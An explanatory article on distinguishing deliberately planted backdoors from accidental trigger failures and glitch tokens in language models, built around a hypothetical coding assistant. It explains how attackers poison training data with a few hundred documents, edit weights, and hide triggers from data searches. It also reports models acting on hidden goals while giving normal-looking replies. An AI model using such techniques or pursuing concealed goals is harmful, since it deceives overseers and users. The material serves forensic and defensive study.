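# Telling deliberate backdoors from accidental rare-input failures in AI models

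## Triggers, misbehavior and the possible causes

A backdoor in an AI model is a hidden behavior that appears only when an input contains a particular feature. Attackers can install one deliberately, but a model that nobody attacked can also behave well on almost all inputs and badly on one odd kind. The two kinds of failure can look the same from the outside.

Suppose a software company gives its engineers a coding assistant that runs on a large language model. For months the code is sound. Then a reviewer notices that the assistant's database code for one project, called Larkspur, repeatedly has the same security flaw. The code inserts whatever a website visitor types directly into a database command, so a hostile visitor could type a command of their own. The flaw disappears when the reviewer sends the same requests with the project renamed Foxglove, and returns when the reviewer changes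 the name back.

The name Larkspur is the trigger, the feature of the input that sets off the misbehavior. The flawed code is the payload, the behavior that appears when the trigger is present. The model reads text as tokens, chunks of a few characters each, and an unusual name may break into two or three of them. The model's response to those tokens depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it. During training, a program shows the model a vast amount of text and adjusts the weights step by step until the model predicts that text well. A trigger can come from this first round of training or from fine-tuning, a shorter second round on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to programming requests.

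Researchers measure a trigger's strength by its attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which adding the trigger produces the payload. They use the term even when there was no attack. For example, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) fine-tunes a small model to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the examples, it adds the phrase "Quartz ledger:" to the front and changes the target answer to agree with the user. A working backdoor of this kind has an attack success rate near 1.00 and leaves accuracy on ordinary questions unchanged at about 0.88.

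Cases outside the laboratory are less clear. The nearest real parallel to Larkspur comes from *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike gave 50 coding tasks to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with and without irrelevant details about the customer. Without those details, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code, compared with 27.2% when the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. The higher rate would mean little without this baseline, because a coding assistant makes some mistakes on any project.

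The sample behind that comparison is also small. CrowdStrike ran each wording 250 times, so the Tibet figure means 68 bad answers against about 48, and a gap of that size could appear by chance somewhere among the 121 wordings it tried. The broader pattern is better evidence, because CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code across mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the religious movement Falun Gong.

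### Four candidate causes

Someone may have planted the Larkspur behavior. The usual method is data poisoning, which means placing examples in the training data to change what the model learns. Here the attacker would add examples that pair the name Larkspur with flawed code and leave the rest of the data alone. An attacker could also fine-tune an existing model and republish it, or edit the weights directly.

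The payload need not be a fixed string of text. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a program that the US intelligence services' research agency ran to find planted backdoors, which it called trojans. Its test team trained language models to answer a question correctly and then, if a trigger phrase was present, continue into an advertisement for an invented product. The models wrote advertisements that were not in their training examples. A backdoored coding assistant could likewise write new flaws to suit each task, leaving reviewers no repeated snippet to search for.

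Accidental contamination of the training data can teach a model an unwanted conditional behavior that is just as specific. Anthropic described an example in the 2025 system card, or technical report, for its model Claude Opus 4. An early version sometimes acted on instructions that no one had given it, such as to dismiss concerns about animal welfare to protect a fictional firm called Jones Foods. This happened most often when the prompt contained a particular tag for marking private reasoning, or when the user asked about animal welfare. Anthropic attributed the behavior to about 150,000 transcripts of its own published experiments, which had entered the training data without the instructions explaining that the setting was fictional, so the model learned to fill in those instructions itself. For Larkspur, the equivalent would be an old public project of the same name, with the same hole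 throughout, that had been copied many times across the web.

Training rewards can have a similar effect. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced its models' growing use of goblin metaphors to a reward it had designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality setting. Answers under that setting made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, a rate per answer nearly eighty times that of other answers.

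A generalization failure occurs when a model errs on an input that its training data did not prepare it to handle. Larkspur might be so rare a string that the model's output gets worse around it. The extreme case is the glitch token, a unit of the model's vocabulary that was rare or absent in training and produces erratic output. More ordinary cases come from shortcuts that work on most inputs and fail on a few. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from an image classifier that nobody had tampered with. Pasting a patch of 25 by 25 pixels into the corner of hummingbird photographs caused the classifier to label 78% of them as juncos, another small bird. The patch resembled a junco's eye and beak.

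A feature like that patch is a natural trigger, meaning an input feature that reliably causes misbehavior in a model nobody tampered with. The term covers both contamination and generalization failure, which are not sharply distinct. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, studied natural triggers in models that analyze and repair software and found that skewed data can be one cause. If a variable name happens to occur mostly in defective programs, a model can learn from that data to treat the name as a sign of a defect, though few people would call the data contaminated.

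The last possibility is that the cause lies outside the weights. A coding assistant is a model inside a larger piece of software, which adds standing instructions (the system prompt), fetches files and runs tools. When an engineer mentions Larkspur, the software may fetch the Larkspur files, and if the old code in them has the hole, the model may copy it. Someone may also have hidden an instruction in one of those files (prompt injection), or the provider may have switched to another version of the model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists causes like these alongside planted backdoors and harm done by a properly working model without any attack. The reviewer's renaming test does not rule out any of these causes, because changing Larkspur to Foxglove also changes which files the software fetches.

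### How the causes mix

An attacker can exploit an accidental flaw. Chen and colleagues looked for natural triggers in 44 combinations of model, task and target output and found them widespread, though weaker than planted ones. They also showed that an outsider could find these triggers without access to the target model's weights by training a substitute model on the target's answers, searching the substitute for triggers, and testing the results on the target. Someone who found the Larkspur fault this way could deliberately trigger it by putting the name in a comment in a victim's code, even though nobody had planted the fault.

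An attacker can also compute a damaging input, called an adversarial example, against a finished model. Reese and colleagues found that these repeatedly complicated their tests, since a small patch that reliably changes a classifier's answer may be a planted trigger or a perturbation that the search itself produced.

Hostile text can also affect a model its author never targeted. For example, a web page might contain hidden instructions meant to manipulate a chatbot that browses the web. A year later, another company's crawler collects the page, and that company trains a new model on it. If the new model then misbehaves whenever the page's odd phrasing appears in its input, this counts as accidental contamination under the definitions used here, because the text was malicious but nobody set out to poison this model. The page's author may still be accountable for trying to manipulate the chatbot.

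DeepSeek-R1 may be an example of a third mixture, in which deliberate training for one behavior accidentally produces another. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. Its preferred guess was that training the model to follow Chinese political rules had unintentionally taught it negative associations with words such as "Uyghurs", and that these associations affected the code it wrote. CrowdStrike had no direct evidence of how the model was trained.

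### Cause and intent are separate questions

How a strange behavior got into a system and whether anyone meant it to be there are separate questions, though people often combine them by asking whether the behavior is "a backdoor or a bug". Two incidents in 2025 with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had nearly the same technical cause but very different human causes. They illustrate the distinction well, although neither involved a rare trigger.

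In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, video games and a streaming service. xAI, the company behind Grok, said an employee had changed the system prompt without authorization to direct a particular response on a political topic (Newsday, 2025). In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI blamed a software update that had brought back retired instructions, which were live for 16 hours. By xAI's account, both incidents came from wrong instructions reaching a model whose weights had not changed, and the instructions were added deliberately in May but accidentally in July. The evidence for both explanations is largely xAI's own statements.

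A behavior can be partly deliberate and partly accidental. The May change to Grok, for example, may not have worked as its author planned. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist who tested Grok that week, thought someone had hard-coded the answer but made a mistake that caused it to appear far more often than intended.

The same training examples, used in the same order in the same training run, produce the same weights whether a saboteur wrote them or a crawler collected them. Even if we knew exactly which examples taught the model the Larkspur flaw, we still wouldn't know who put them there or why. Evidence about that has to come from people and records, such as who uploaded a file, who approved a dataset or who stood to gain.

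### What depends on the answer

The most urgent decision is what to withdraw. If retrieved files explain the Larkspur flaw, the company can fix the files and keep the model. If the flaw is in a base model that many firms have fine-tuned, their products may have it too. Liu and colleagues argued that a model with an injected backdoor is malicious and nobody should use it, but that users can live with natural triggers if they take care. That seems reasonable for a bird classifier but less convincing for a coding assistant, because a security hole in a payment system is equally easy to exploit whether it was planted or accidental.

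Repairs also differ. Liu and colleagues found planted backdoors easier to train away than natural ones, which can reflect a real resemblance between two categories. Anthropic knew the source of its problem and retrained Claude Opus 4 on the prompts from the published experiments, paired with answers modeled on those of an earlier, unaffected model. This removed most of the behavior but not all of it. OpenAI dropped the reward that caused its problem and filtered its training data, but its next model, GPT-5.5, had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company had to rely on an added instruction. Planted backdoors may be no easier to remove completely. Reese and colleagues consider doing so without harming normal performance an unsolved problem.

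A wrong answer about intent can also do harm. Liu and colleagues found that, in one round of the competition that Reese and colleagues describe, up to 40% of the 552 clean models contained natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones. Each of these models could cause a false alarm, in which someone reports a clean model or a natural trigger as a planted backdoor. The developer would then be accused of sabotage or of failing to prevent it. A developer cleared of sabotage may still have been careless, for example in choosing to train on unfiltered web pages.

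Knowing the cause also helps an investigator decide where else to look. A saboteur may have planted several unrelated triggers, and the test team that Reese and colleagues describe put up to four in one model. Some of those worked only on one class of input, or only in one position in an image, so an investigator who tried the right trigger in the wrong setting would find nothing. Triggers left by contamination have a common source. Once OpenAI knew what its reward had favored, it searched its data and found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as well as the goblins. If Larkspur is a generalization failure, other rare project names are the natural thing to test next.

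### What the investigator can reach

How well anyone can answer these questions depends on their access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, submit them and analyze the outputs. White-box access is full access to the system, including its weights, its internal activity as it processes an input, and the ability to fine-tune it. Grey-box access is partial access between the two. The paper treats information about how a developer built and deployed a system as a separate kind of access, called "outside-the-box" access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun instead include training data in white-box access. In what follows, white-box means weights and internals only, because people often have access to either these or the training data, but not both.

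In the Larkspur case the company probably rents its model. It can read its own prompts, logs and retrieved files, which may be enough to find a cause outside the weights, but it cannot inspect the model's internals. The provider can, and may also hold the training data. An outside regulator may only be able to send requests. Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through an invented incident at a financial firm with these three parties, who reach conclusions about it with medium, high and low confidence.

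Access to a model's weights is not enough by itself to show whether a failure was deliberate. CrowdStrike ran the full DeepSeek-R1 model directly, which let it rule out the effect of any filters in DeepSeek's app. It did not have DeepSeek's training data or records, and could not determine why the model's code got worse.

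## How training data create triggers, by design or by accident

A model acquires a trigger when some of its training examples pair a rare feature with an unusual behavior and little in the rest of the data contradicts them. This happens the same way whether an attacker wrote those examples or a developer collected them by accident. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of data poisoning by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), describes how an attacker adds samples that contain a chosen pattern and carry a chosen label, so that the model learns a strong correlation between the two.

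### The arithmetic of a trigger

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training examples. For a language model, the loss on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct text. An example therefore adds almost nothing to the total loss when the model confidently predicts the correct text, but a lot when it confidently predicts something else.

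Suppose D is the set of ordinary examples and Dₚ is a much smaller set that pairs the name Larkspur with flawed database code. In notation close to that of Cinà and colleagues, the total loss is

L(θ) = Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ ∈ D ℓ(θ; x, y) + Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ ∈ Dₚ ℓ(θ; x, y)

where θ stands for the weights, x for a prompt, y for the answer that the model should learn to give, and ℓ for the loss on one example.

A drastically simplified coding assistant with only two adjustable numbers shows what happens when training reduces this sum. One number, b, is the assistant's general tendency to write flawed code, and the other, w, is the extra tendency when the name Larkspur appears. The probability of flawed code is σ(b + w) when the name is present and σ(b) when it is absent, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Since w has no effect on examples without the name, training on them leaves the association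 with Larkspur unchanged, however many there are.

Examples that mention Larkspur and contain sound code weaken the trigger. If the data hold m flawed examples with the name and k sound ones, the loss is lowest when the model gives flawed code a probability of m/(m + k) whenever it sees the name. With 250 flawed examples and 10 sound ones, that is 96%. If Larkspur were a popular project with 10,000 sound examples, the probability would be only 2.4%. Attackers therefore tend to pick nonsense phrases as triggers, and accidental triggers tend to form around odd names and formats.

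So far, nothing forces the flaw to depend on the name. If every example in a fine-tuning set mentions Larkspur and every answer is flawed, the loss depends only on the total b + w. Setting b to 4 and w to 0 gives a 98% chance of flawed code with or without the name. Setting b to −4 and w to 8 gives a 98% chance with the name and 2% without. Both settings fit the examples equally well, but only the second makes Larkspur a trigger.

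Training on contrasting examples, which are similar database requests that leave out the name Larkspur and have sound answers, makes the flaw specific to Larkspur. Each one adds about 4.02 to the loss if b is 4, but only about 0.02 if b is −4, so training lowers b and raises w. An attacker who wants to stay hidden can write such examples, but the rest of an ordinary training set often has the same effect.

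In a real network, the weights that process Larkspur also process every other project name, so an association can spill over to similar inputs, and later training on unrelated text can erode it. How far it spills over is hard to predict. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) planted a trigger phrase that cited section 3.2 of the internet standard RFC 8472 and made the model return the verdict "benign". The researchers expected the model to learn a general rule that citing any technical authority with a section number has this effect. They tried 42 opening phrases, including citations of other standards and other sections, and found that the model had learned something narrower.

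Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied training data that contain no contrast. They fine-tuned two small language models on four behaviors, including mentioning goblins and confirming users' wrong answers. Every example in a run carried the same system prompt, chosen from a list of 15, which gave 120 fine-tuned models. For each model, the researchers subtracted the average rate of the behavior under other prompts from its rate under the training prompt. A large difference meant that the behavior depended on the training prompt.

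A behavior learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while behaviors learned under some stranger prompts hardly spread at all. The stranger the prompt, measured by how far it shifted the model's internal activity from its default state, the less the behavior tended to spread. The correlation between strangeness and narrowness was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other, so even the stronger correlation leaves about half of the variation unexplained. In terms of the simplified assistant, training seems to change w when the context is unusual and b when it is ordinary.

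Whether the same final training examples create a trigger or a general behavior can also depend on the model's earlier training. Zhao and colleagues first trained models to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained them on the same behavior under another prompt. The earlier training reduced the gap in goblin mentions between the training prompt and other prompts from 63.5 percentage points to 4.8.

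### Planting a trigger with a few hundred documents

Attackers have several ways to get examples into training data. Cinà and colleagues distinguish between developers who train a model from scratch on outside data, those who fine-tune a downloaded model, and those who outsource all training to another company. The public web is an obvious place to put poisoned text. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues argued that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text that developers take from Wikipedia.

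Earlier research usually measured poison as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. If an attack's success depended on that share, large models would be safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to write far more poison to reach the same share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, with the largest experiments of this kind at the time.

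The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The models trained on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a standard ratio, except for some of the smaller ones, which got half or double that amount. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a short trigger string and then several hundred random tokens. The trigger was meant to make the model produce gibberish, which is easy to measure in a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions.

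Souly and colleagues had the models continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the results, a measure of how improbable each successive token is. An increase of 50 meant that the text had visibly broken down. With 250 documents, the increase passed 200 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Using 100 documents did not work. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

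This is roughly what the simplified assistant predicts, since text without the trigger does not affect what the trigger does. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which could hide some dilution by clean text. That is less likely to be the whole explanation, because in the same study's fine-tuning experiments with a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack success rate.

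Those fine-tuning experiments also show how an attacker can train a model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger is present. For every harmful question with the trigger and a compliant answer, the training data included a harmful question without it, followed by a refusal. The resulting models still refused when the trigger was missing or replaced by a similar phrase, and their scores on standard tests hardly changed.

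How the poisoned examples are grouped during training also matters. Training software reads examples in batches and updates the weights once per batch. When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned examples into each batch, the attack needed more of them in total to succeed. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the pairing, but they did not test this directly.

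Training on clean text can weaken a backdoor, but it can also make the backdoor more precise for a time, and so harder to notice. In another experiment, the team trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after three Latin-sounding words. When the poisoned examples were concentrated near the end of training, the model sometimes switched languages after similar phrases too. Further training on clean text soon corrected that mistake, while the response to the real trigger faded much more slowly.

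These results do not mean that 250 web pages would plant a flaw like the one in Larkspur in a commercial coding assistant. Gibberish and a change of language are simple payloads, and Souly and colleagues do not know whether subtler ones would need more examples. The backdoors they planted in the first round of training also did not survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Earlier researchers found backdoors that survived such training in larger models, but had inserted them during fine-tuning.

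An attacker with access to the model file can also edit the weights directly. In the simplified assistant, that would mean setting w to 8 by hand. In a real network, the attacker would calculate a small change to some of the weights that makes the trigger produce the chosen output. The attacker may use a few sample sentences to calculate the change, but those sentences never enter anyone's training set, so a developer could search every document the model had learned from and find nothing wrong.

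### Triggers nobody planned

The fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4 can be explained the same way, with about 150,000 transcripts of published experiments in place of the attacker's 250 documents. The answers in those transcripts made sense only with the system prompt, which was missing, so a model in training could predict the text better by filling in the instructions itself.

In one test, Anthropic asked an early version of the model how it was and started the model's reply with the tag that had marked private reasoning in the experiments. The model wrote out five goals, including the ones about Jones Foods and animal welfare. It then noted that the greeting was unrelated to these goals and gave a friendly reply that would have looked normal to someone who read only the final answer.

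Anthropic thought the contamination was worse because the set of transcripts was large and its distinctive format resembled one that the company uses in later stages of training. The main evidence that the transcripts were the cause is content, which is unusually good evidence here because few other documents could have taught the model about an invented chicken company with these particular demands. Anthropic also ran several small experiments to see whether the transcripts had changed the model's behavior more broadly, and concluded that this was very unlikely.

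Anthropic's retraining added examples that contained the trigger but not the payload, which raised k in the fraction m/(m + k). This made the payload less likely but not impossible, which would explain why some of the behavior remained. To keep the problem from recurring, Anthropic began adding machine-readable marker strings to the transcripts it publishes, so that developers can filter those transcripts out of future training data.

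Researchers outside a company can rarely check an explanation like this one, because they cannot see the training data. Tülu 3, a language model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is an exception because its developers published everything used in the later rounds of training, including about 940,000 examples in the main set. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched those examples for the sources of odd behavior.

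One set of about 11,000 training examples was meant to teach Tülu 3 to push back when a user was wrong. In about 250 of them, the user asked when a historical figure had invented something that someone else invented, such as James Watt and the airplane, and the answer corrected the mistake. The model learned to object to the form of the question, so when someone asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it wrongly replied that he hadn't.

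Murray and colleagues then retrained models on different mixtures of examples, which gives better evidence of cause than a match in wording does. Removing the false-invention questions reduced the wrong denials. Adding questions of the same form about real inventions, with correct answers, also reduced them, and the models still rejected false inventions more than 90% of the time. The number of examples happens to match the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. The two studies trained different behaviors at different stages, but both show how little data a conditional behavior can need.

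Other triggers in Tülu 3 came from uneven data in which no single example was wrong. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training set, and 85% of those uses are in one collection of programming exercises, so the model tends to answer formally worded questions with code even when they aren't about programming. The model also learned to refuse many harmless questions about the iPhone 13 from several examples in which the assistant declined to give technical details about that phone. Whoever wrote the refusals probably wanted to protect confidential information, but the phone's name was an easier pattern to learn.

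Accidental triggers can be very precise. Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, many versions of one simple question, 20 times each. The model wrongly said no every time they asked "Is 2+5=7?" but never when they asked "Can 2+5=7?" "Does" also produced the error, while "Would" did not. Nobody outside Anthropic can trace the error to particular training examples, so its cause remains unproven. Still, an investigator who took this dependence on a single word as a sign of sabotage would probably be wrong.

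One reason for this precision is that ordinary data provide contrast without anyone planning it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and helpful, harmless conversations. Earlier work had shown that training on the insecure code alone makes a model give harmful or extreme answers to questions unrelated to programming. When as little as a tenth of the data was ordinary conversations, that problem seemed to go away, and fewer than 0.4% of answers to standard test questions were bad.

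The researchers then added a system prompt that told the model to write its answer inside a template for Python code. With this prompt, a model trained on 90% insecure code gave bad answers 25.0% of the time, and one trained on 20% insecure code still did so 22.3% of the time. Training on good conversations had improved the model's behavior in conversations, but had done much less to change its behavior in settings that looked like code. In the terms used above, it had lowered b and left much of w in place.

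Further training on good data worked better in this experiment. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a model first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, the share of bad answers under the template prompt fell to 0.41%. That was still about ten times the rate without the prompt, but a tester would need to ask many questions to notice it.

A behavior trained to appear under one trigger can also spread beyond it, as happened when OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins. OpenAI had rewarded creature metaphors only under the "Nerdy" setting, but as mentions rose there during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI described a loop in which developers reuse a model's answers as examples for later training, as they often do. Mentions of goblins that had been encouraged by the reward could then enter the next model's fine-tuning data, where nothing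 tied them to the original setting. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

Text that people wrote to attack existing chatbots may create triggers in later ones. Some security writers report that newer models drop their restrictions more readily when a prompt mentions Pliny the Liberator, a well-known writer of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Jailbreaks and accounts of their success circulate widely online, so a model could learn to associate the name with compliance. The evidence is anecdotal and much weaker than the evidence for Claude Opus 4 or Tülu 3.

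### Triggers missing from the training data

In the cases so far, the trigger usually appeared in the training data, so an investigator with access to the data could search for it. But models generalize from their examples, so a feature that was absent from the training data may also set off a behavior.

Dubiński and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on recipes. In the training set, 20% of the recipes were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were safe and had no fish. They then tested the model on questions unrelated to cooking. It gave no harmful answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the road trip became a fishing trip. Asking how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry produced 4.3% harmful answers, compared with none when the question didn't mention the industry. No recipe had mentioned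 careers at sea. The model had learned to associate bad behavior with a whole subject, and that behavior included much more than suggesting poisoned food.

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "inductive backdoor" for a backdoor that a model acquires by generalizing from a pattern, so that it can respond to a trigger that was absent from its training data. In one experiment, the researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format. The trained model usually identified itself as ChatGPT and behaved well, but when a prompt asked for the unusual format, it took on the Hitler persona and gave harmful answers on other subjects.

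Dubiński and colleagues used the same examples to test inoculation prompting, a safety technique that Anthropic has used in training Claude. The developer adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behavior seem expected, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. The developer hopes the model will connect the behavior with the instruction instead of learning it as a general habit. In this experiment, the added instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character".

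The technique appeared to work in nine of ten models. They gave their name as Hitler almost every time the prompt included the instruction, but rarely or never without it, even when the prompt asked for the unusual format. However, instructions that the researchers had never used in training also brought the persona back in some models. These included "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite of the original. With the instruction to be funny, some models never called themselves Hitler, while others trained on the same data did so in up to 90% of answers.

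In this experiment, a harmless request to be funny could bring out a Hitler persona because of an inoculation instruction meant to prevent that persona. An investigator who found this trigger might well suspect sabotage. A different inoculation instruction, which asked for the answer a well-known twentieth-century person might have given, left a much narrower trigger, and only very similar wording brought the persona back.

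Other researchers have found the same side effect. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* examines seven experimental setups and argues that models often learn patterns in training data as conditions for a behavior, including patterns that researchers did not mean to test. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found what it calls "surprising backdoors" after inoculation prompting in some of its experiments. In one setup, however, it found no clear backdoor beyond what the model already did before fine-tuning. Comparison with the original model is important because a strange system prompt can change any model's behavior for reasons that may have nothing to do with the suspect examples.

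Inductive backdoors may also work differently inside the model. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) found a set of internal features (recurring patterns of activity) that different planted backdoors have in common. These features acted like a switch for whatever behavior the attacker had chosen, including harmful compliance, refusal and slanted opinions. In a model with an inductive backdoor, they were only weakly active. Two other features controlled the behavior, and they responded specifically to Hebrew text and to content about Israel. A detector that relied on the shared features would therefore have missed this backdoor. One model is weak evidence of a general difference, but the result suggests that a model with no sign of an ordinary backdoor switch could still have other learned triggers.

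Attackers can also keep a trigger out of the training data. Souly and colleagues cite Bouaziz and colleagues (2025), who used optimization to design training text that taught a model how to respond to particular prompts without including those prompts. If someone had done this with Larkspur, a search of the training data for the name would find only innocent examples or none.

### Why the association does not identify its author

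The loss function is computed from the training examples, regardless of why anyone wrote or collected them. Dubiński and colleagues note that harmful examples may reach a training set through poisoning or by accident. In either case, a developer will usually mix them with much more good data, which can hide the harmful behavior unless a trigger is present.

The behavior itself therefore gives an investigator few clues. A narrow trigger can arise without planning, as when Claude Haiku's errors changed with a single verb. The payload can also be something nobody chose, as when GPT-4o went from poisoned fish recipes to harmful advice on unrelated subjects. If CrowdStrike's guess about DeepSeek-R1 is right, the flaws in its code are also a side effect of training for something else.

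Methods for tracing a model's behavior to its training data may find the examples that created a trigger without showing whether someone planted them deliberately. Suppose the provider of the coding assistant found 250 files in its training data that paired Larkspur with the same security hole. An attacker could have uploaded them all under different names, or one careless programmer could have written the code and 249 others could have copied it.

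## How rare inputs break models that nobody attacked

The triggers described so far came from training examples that taught a model something unwanted. A model can also fail on an input because its training data contained almost nothing similar, or because the input breaks a pattern that held for nearly all of that data. The results range from gibberish to a repeatable error that an attacker could exploit.

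### How a vocabulary acquires glitch tokens

Developers fix a language model's vocabulary before they train the model. A program called a tokenizer usually builds it by byte-pair encoding. The program starts with single characters or bytes, finds the most frequent pair of neighbors in a sample of text, and joins that pair into a new token. It repeats this step until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, often between 30,000 and 260,000 tokens. Common words become single tokens, and so do odd strings that were frequent in the sample.

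The developers then train the model, usually on a different and much larger body of text. If a string was common in the tokenizer's sample but nearly absent from the training text, the vocabulary contains a token that the model had almost no chance to learn.

In early 2023, the researchers Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found the best-known example while grouping the tokens of GPT-2 and related models by similarity. One cluster contained strange strings, including "SolidGoldMagikarp". When they asked an OpenAI model to repeat that string, it answered "distribute". The string was the username of a prolific member of a Reddit forum where people count upward together. The forum's posts were apparently in the text used to build the tokenizer but not in the text used to train the model.

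The same token can fail in one model and work in another. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) confirmed SolidGoldMagikarp as a glitch token in GPT-J and Phi-2, but not in GPT-2, whose vocabulary both models reuse. That vocabulary probably matched the newer models' training text less well than it matched GPT-2's.

A single document can be enough to create such a token. The developers of StarCoder2, a code model, published their tokenizer's data, which let Land and Bartolo trace several strange tokens to their origins. One file of solutions to a word game, sorted by dialect, had produced tokens such as "Ostschwizertütsch". Byte-pair encoding also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary contains both the username "TheNitromeFan" and the shorter "TheNitrome", which the encoding created while building the full name. Whenever the full name appears, the tokenizer uses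 the longer token, so the shorter one hardly ever reaches the model.

### Finding glitch tokens in the weights

An under-trained token leaves signs in the weights. Every token has an input embedding, a list of numbers that represents it on its way into the network. Training adjusts this embedding whenever the token appears in the text. When the token is absent, the only thing that changes the embedding in many models is weight decay, a routine step that shrinks the weights slightly at every update. With a learning rate η and a decay setting λ, an embedding e₀ that no text ever touches becomes

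eₜ = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ e₀

after t updates. If η is 0.0003 and λ is 0.1, then 100,000 updates leave the embedding with about 5% of its original length. An unusually short input embedding is therefore the first indicator that Land and Bartolo use.

Their second indicator comes from the output embeddings, which the model uses to score each token as a candidate for the next position. The score of token i is the product uᵢ · h, where uᵢ is its output embedding and h is the network's internal representation of the text so far. At each update, training lowers the scores of all the wrong candidates by moving their embeddings slightly in the direction of −h. A token that is never the right answer receives only pushes of this kind, so all such tokens drift in roughly the same direction. Land and Bartolo average the output embeddings of tokens known to be unused, such as reserved placeholders, and call the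 result u_ref. They then calculate how far each token's direction is from it:

C(i) = 1 − (uᵢ · u_ref) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖u_ref‖)

A value near zero means the token resembles the unused ones. Unlike the first indicator, this one also works for models that use a single table for both kinds of embedding.

The indicators only rank tokens by suspicion, so Land and Bartolo then check the model's behavior. They test the most suspicious 2% of tokens with repetitive prompts that would make a normal token almost certain to come next. If the suspect token's probability stays below 1% on all the prompts, they count it as confirmed.

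OLMo v1.7 is an open model with published training data, which made it possible to check the whole procedure. The indicators closely tracked how often each token had appeared in training, from tokens that never appeared to the most common ones. Testing all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191, while testing only the 993 most suspicious confirmed 175, so the shortcut missed about 8% of the confirmed tokens.

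The table shows some of the counts from Land and Bartolo.

| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 993 | 178 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |

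GPT-NeoX and OLMo offer the clearest evidence that glitch tokens come from a mismatch between the tokenizer's training data and the model's. GPT-NeoX's developers trained the tokenizer and the model on the same collection of text, while OLMo's developers used the same tokenizer but trained their model on other text. OLMo has nearly eighteen times as many confirmed glitch tokens. The count for Qwen1.5 is probably too low, because 83% of the tokens tested failed and there were likely more glitch tokens beyond the 2% cutoff.

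The indicators depend on training details that developers don't always publish. GPT-NeoX's training software applied weight decay only to weights in use at each step, and the first version of OLMo had no weight decay, so the embeddings of unseen tokens did not shrink toward zero. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (2025), a forum post, used the weights of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss to argue that GPT-5's training text included phrases from adult websites. A commenter raised a similar objection, warning that several influences affect an embedding's length and that the argument from weight decay assumes training settings OpenAI may not have used.

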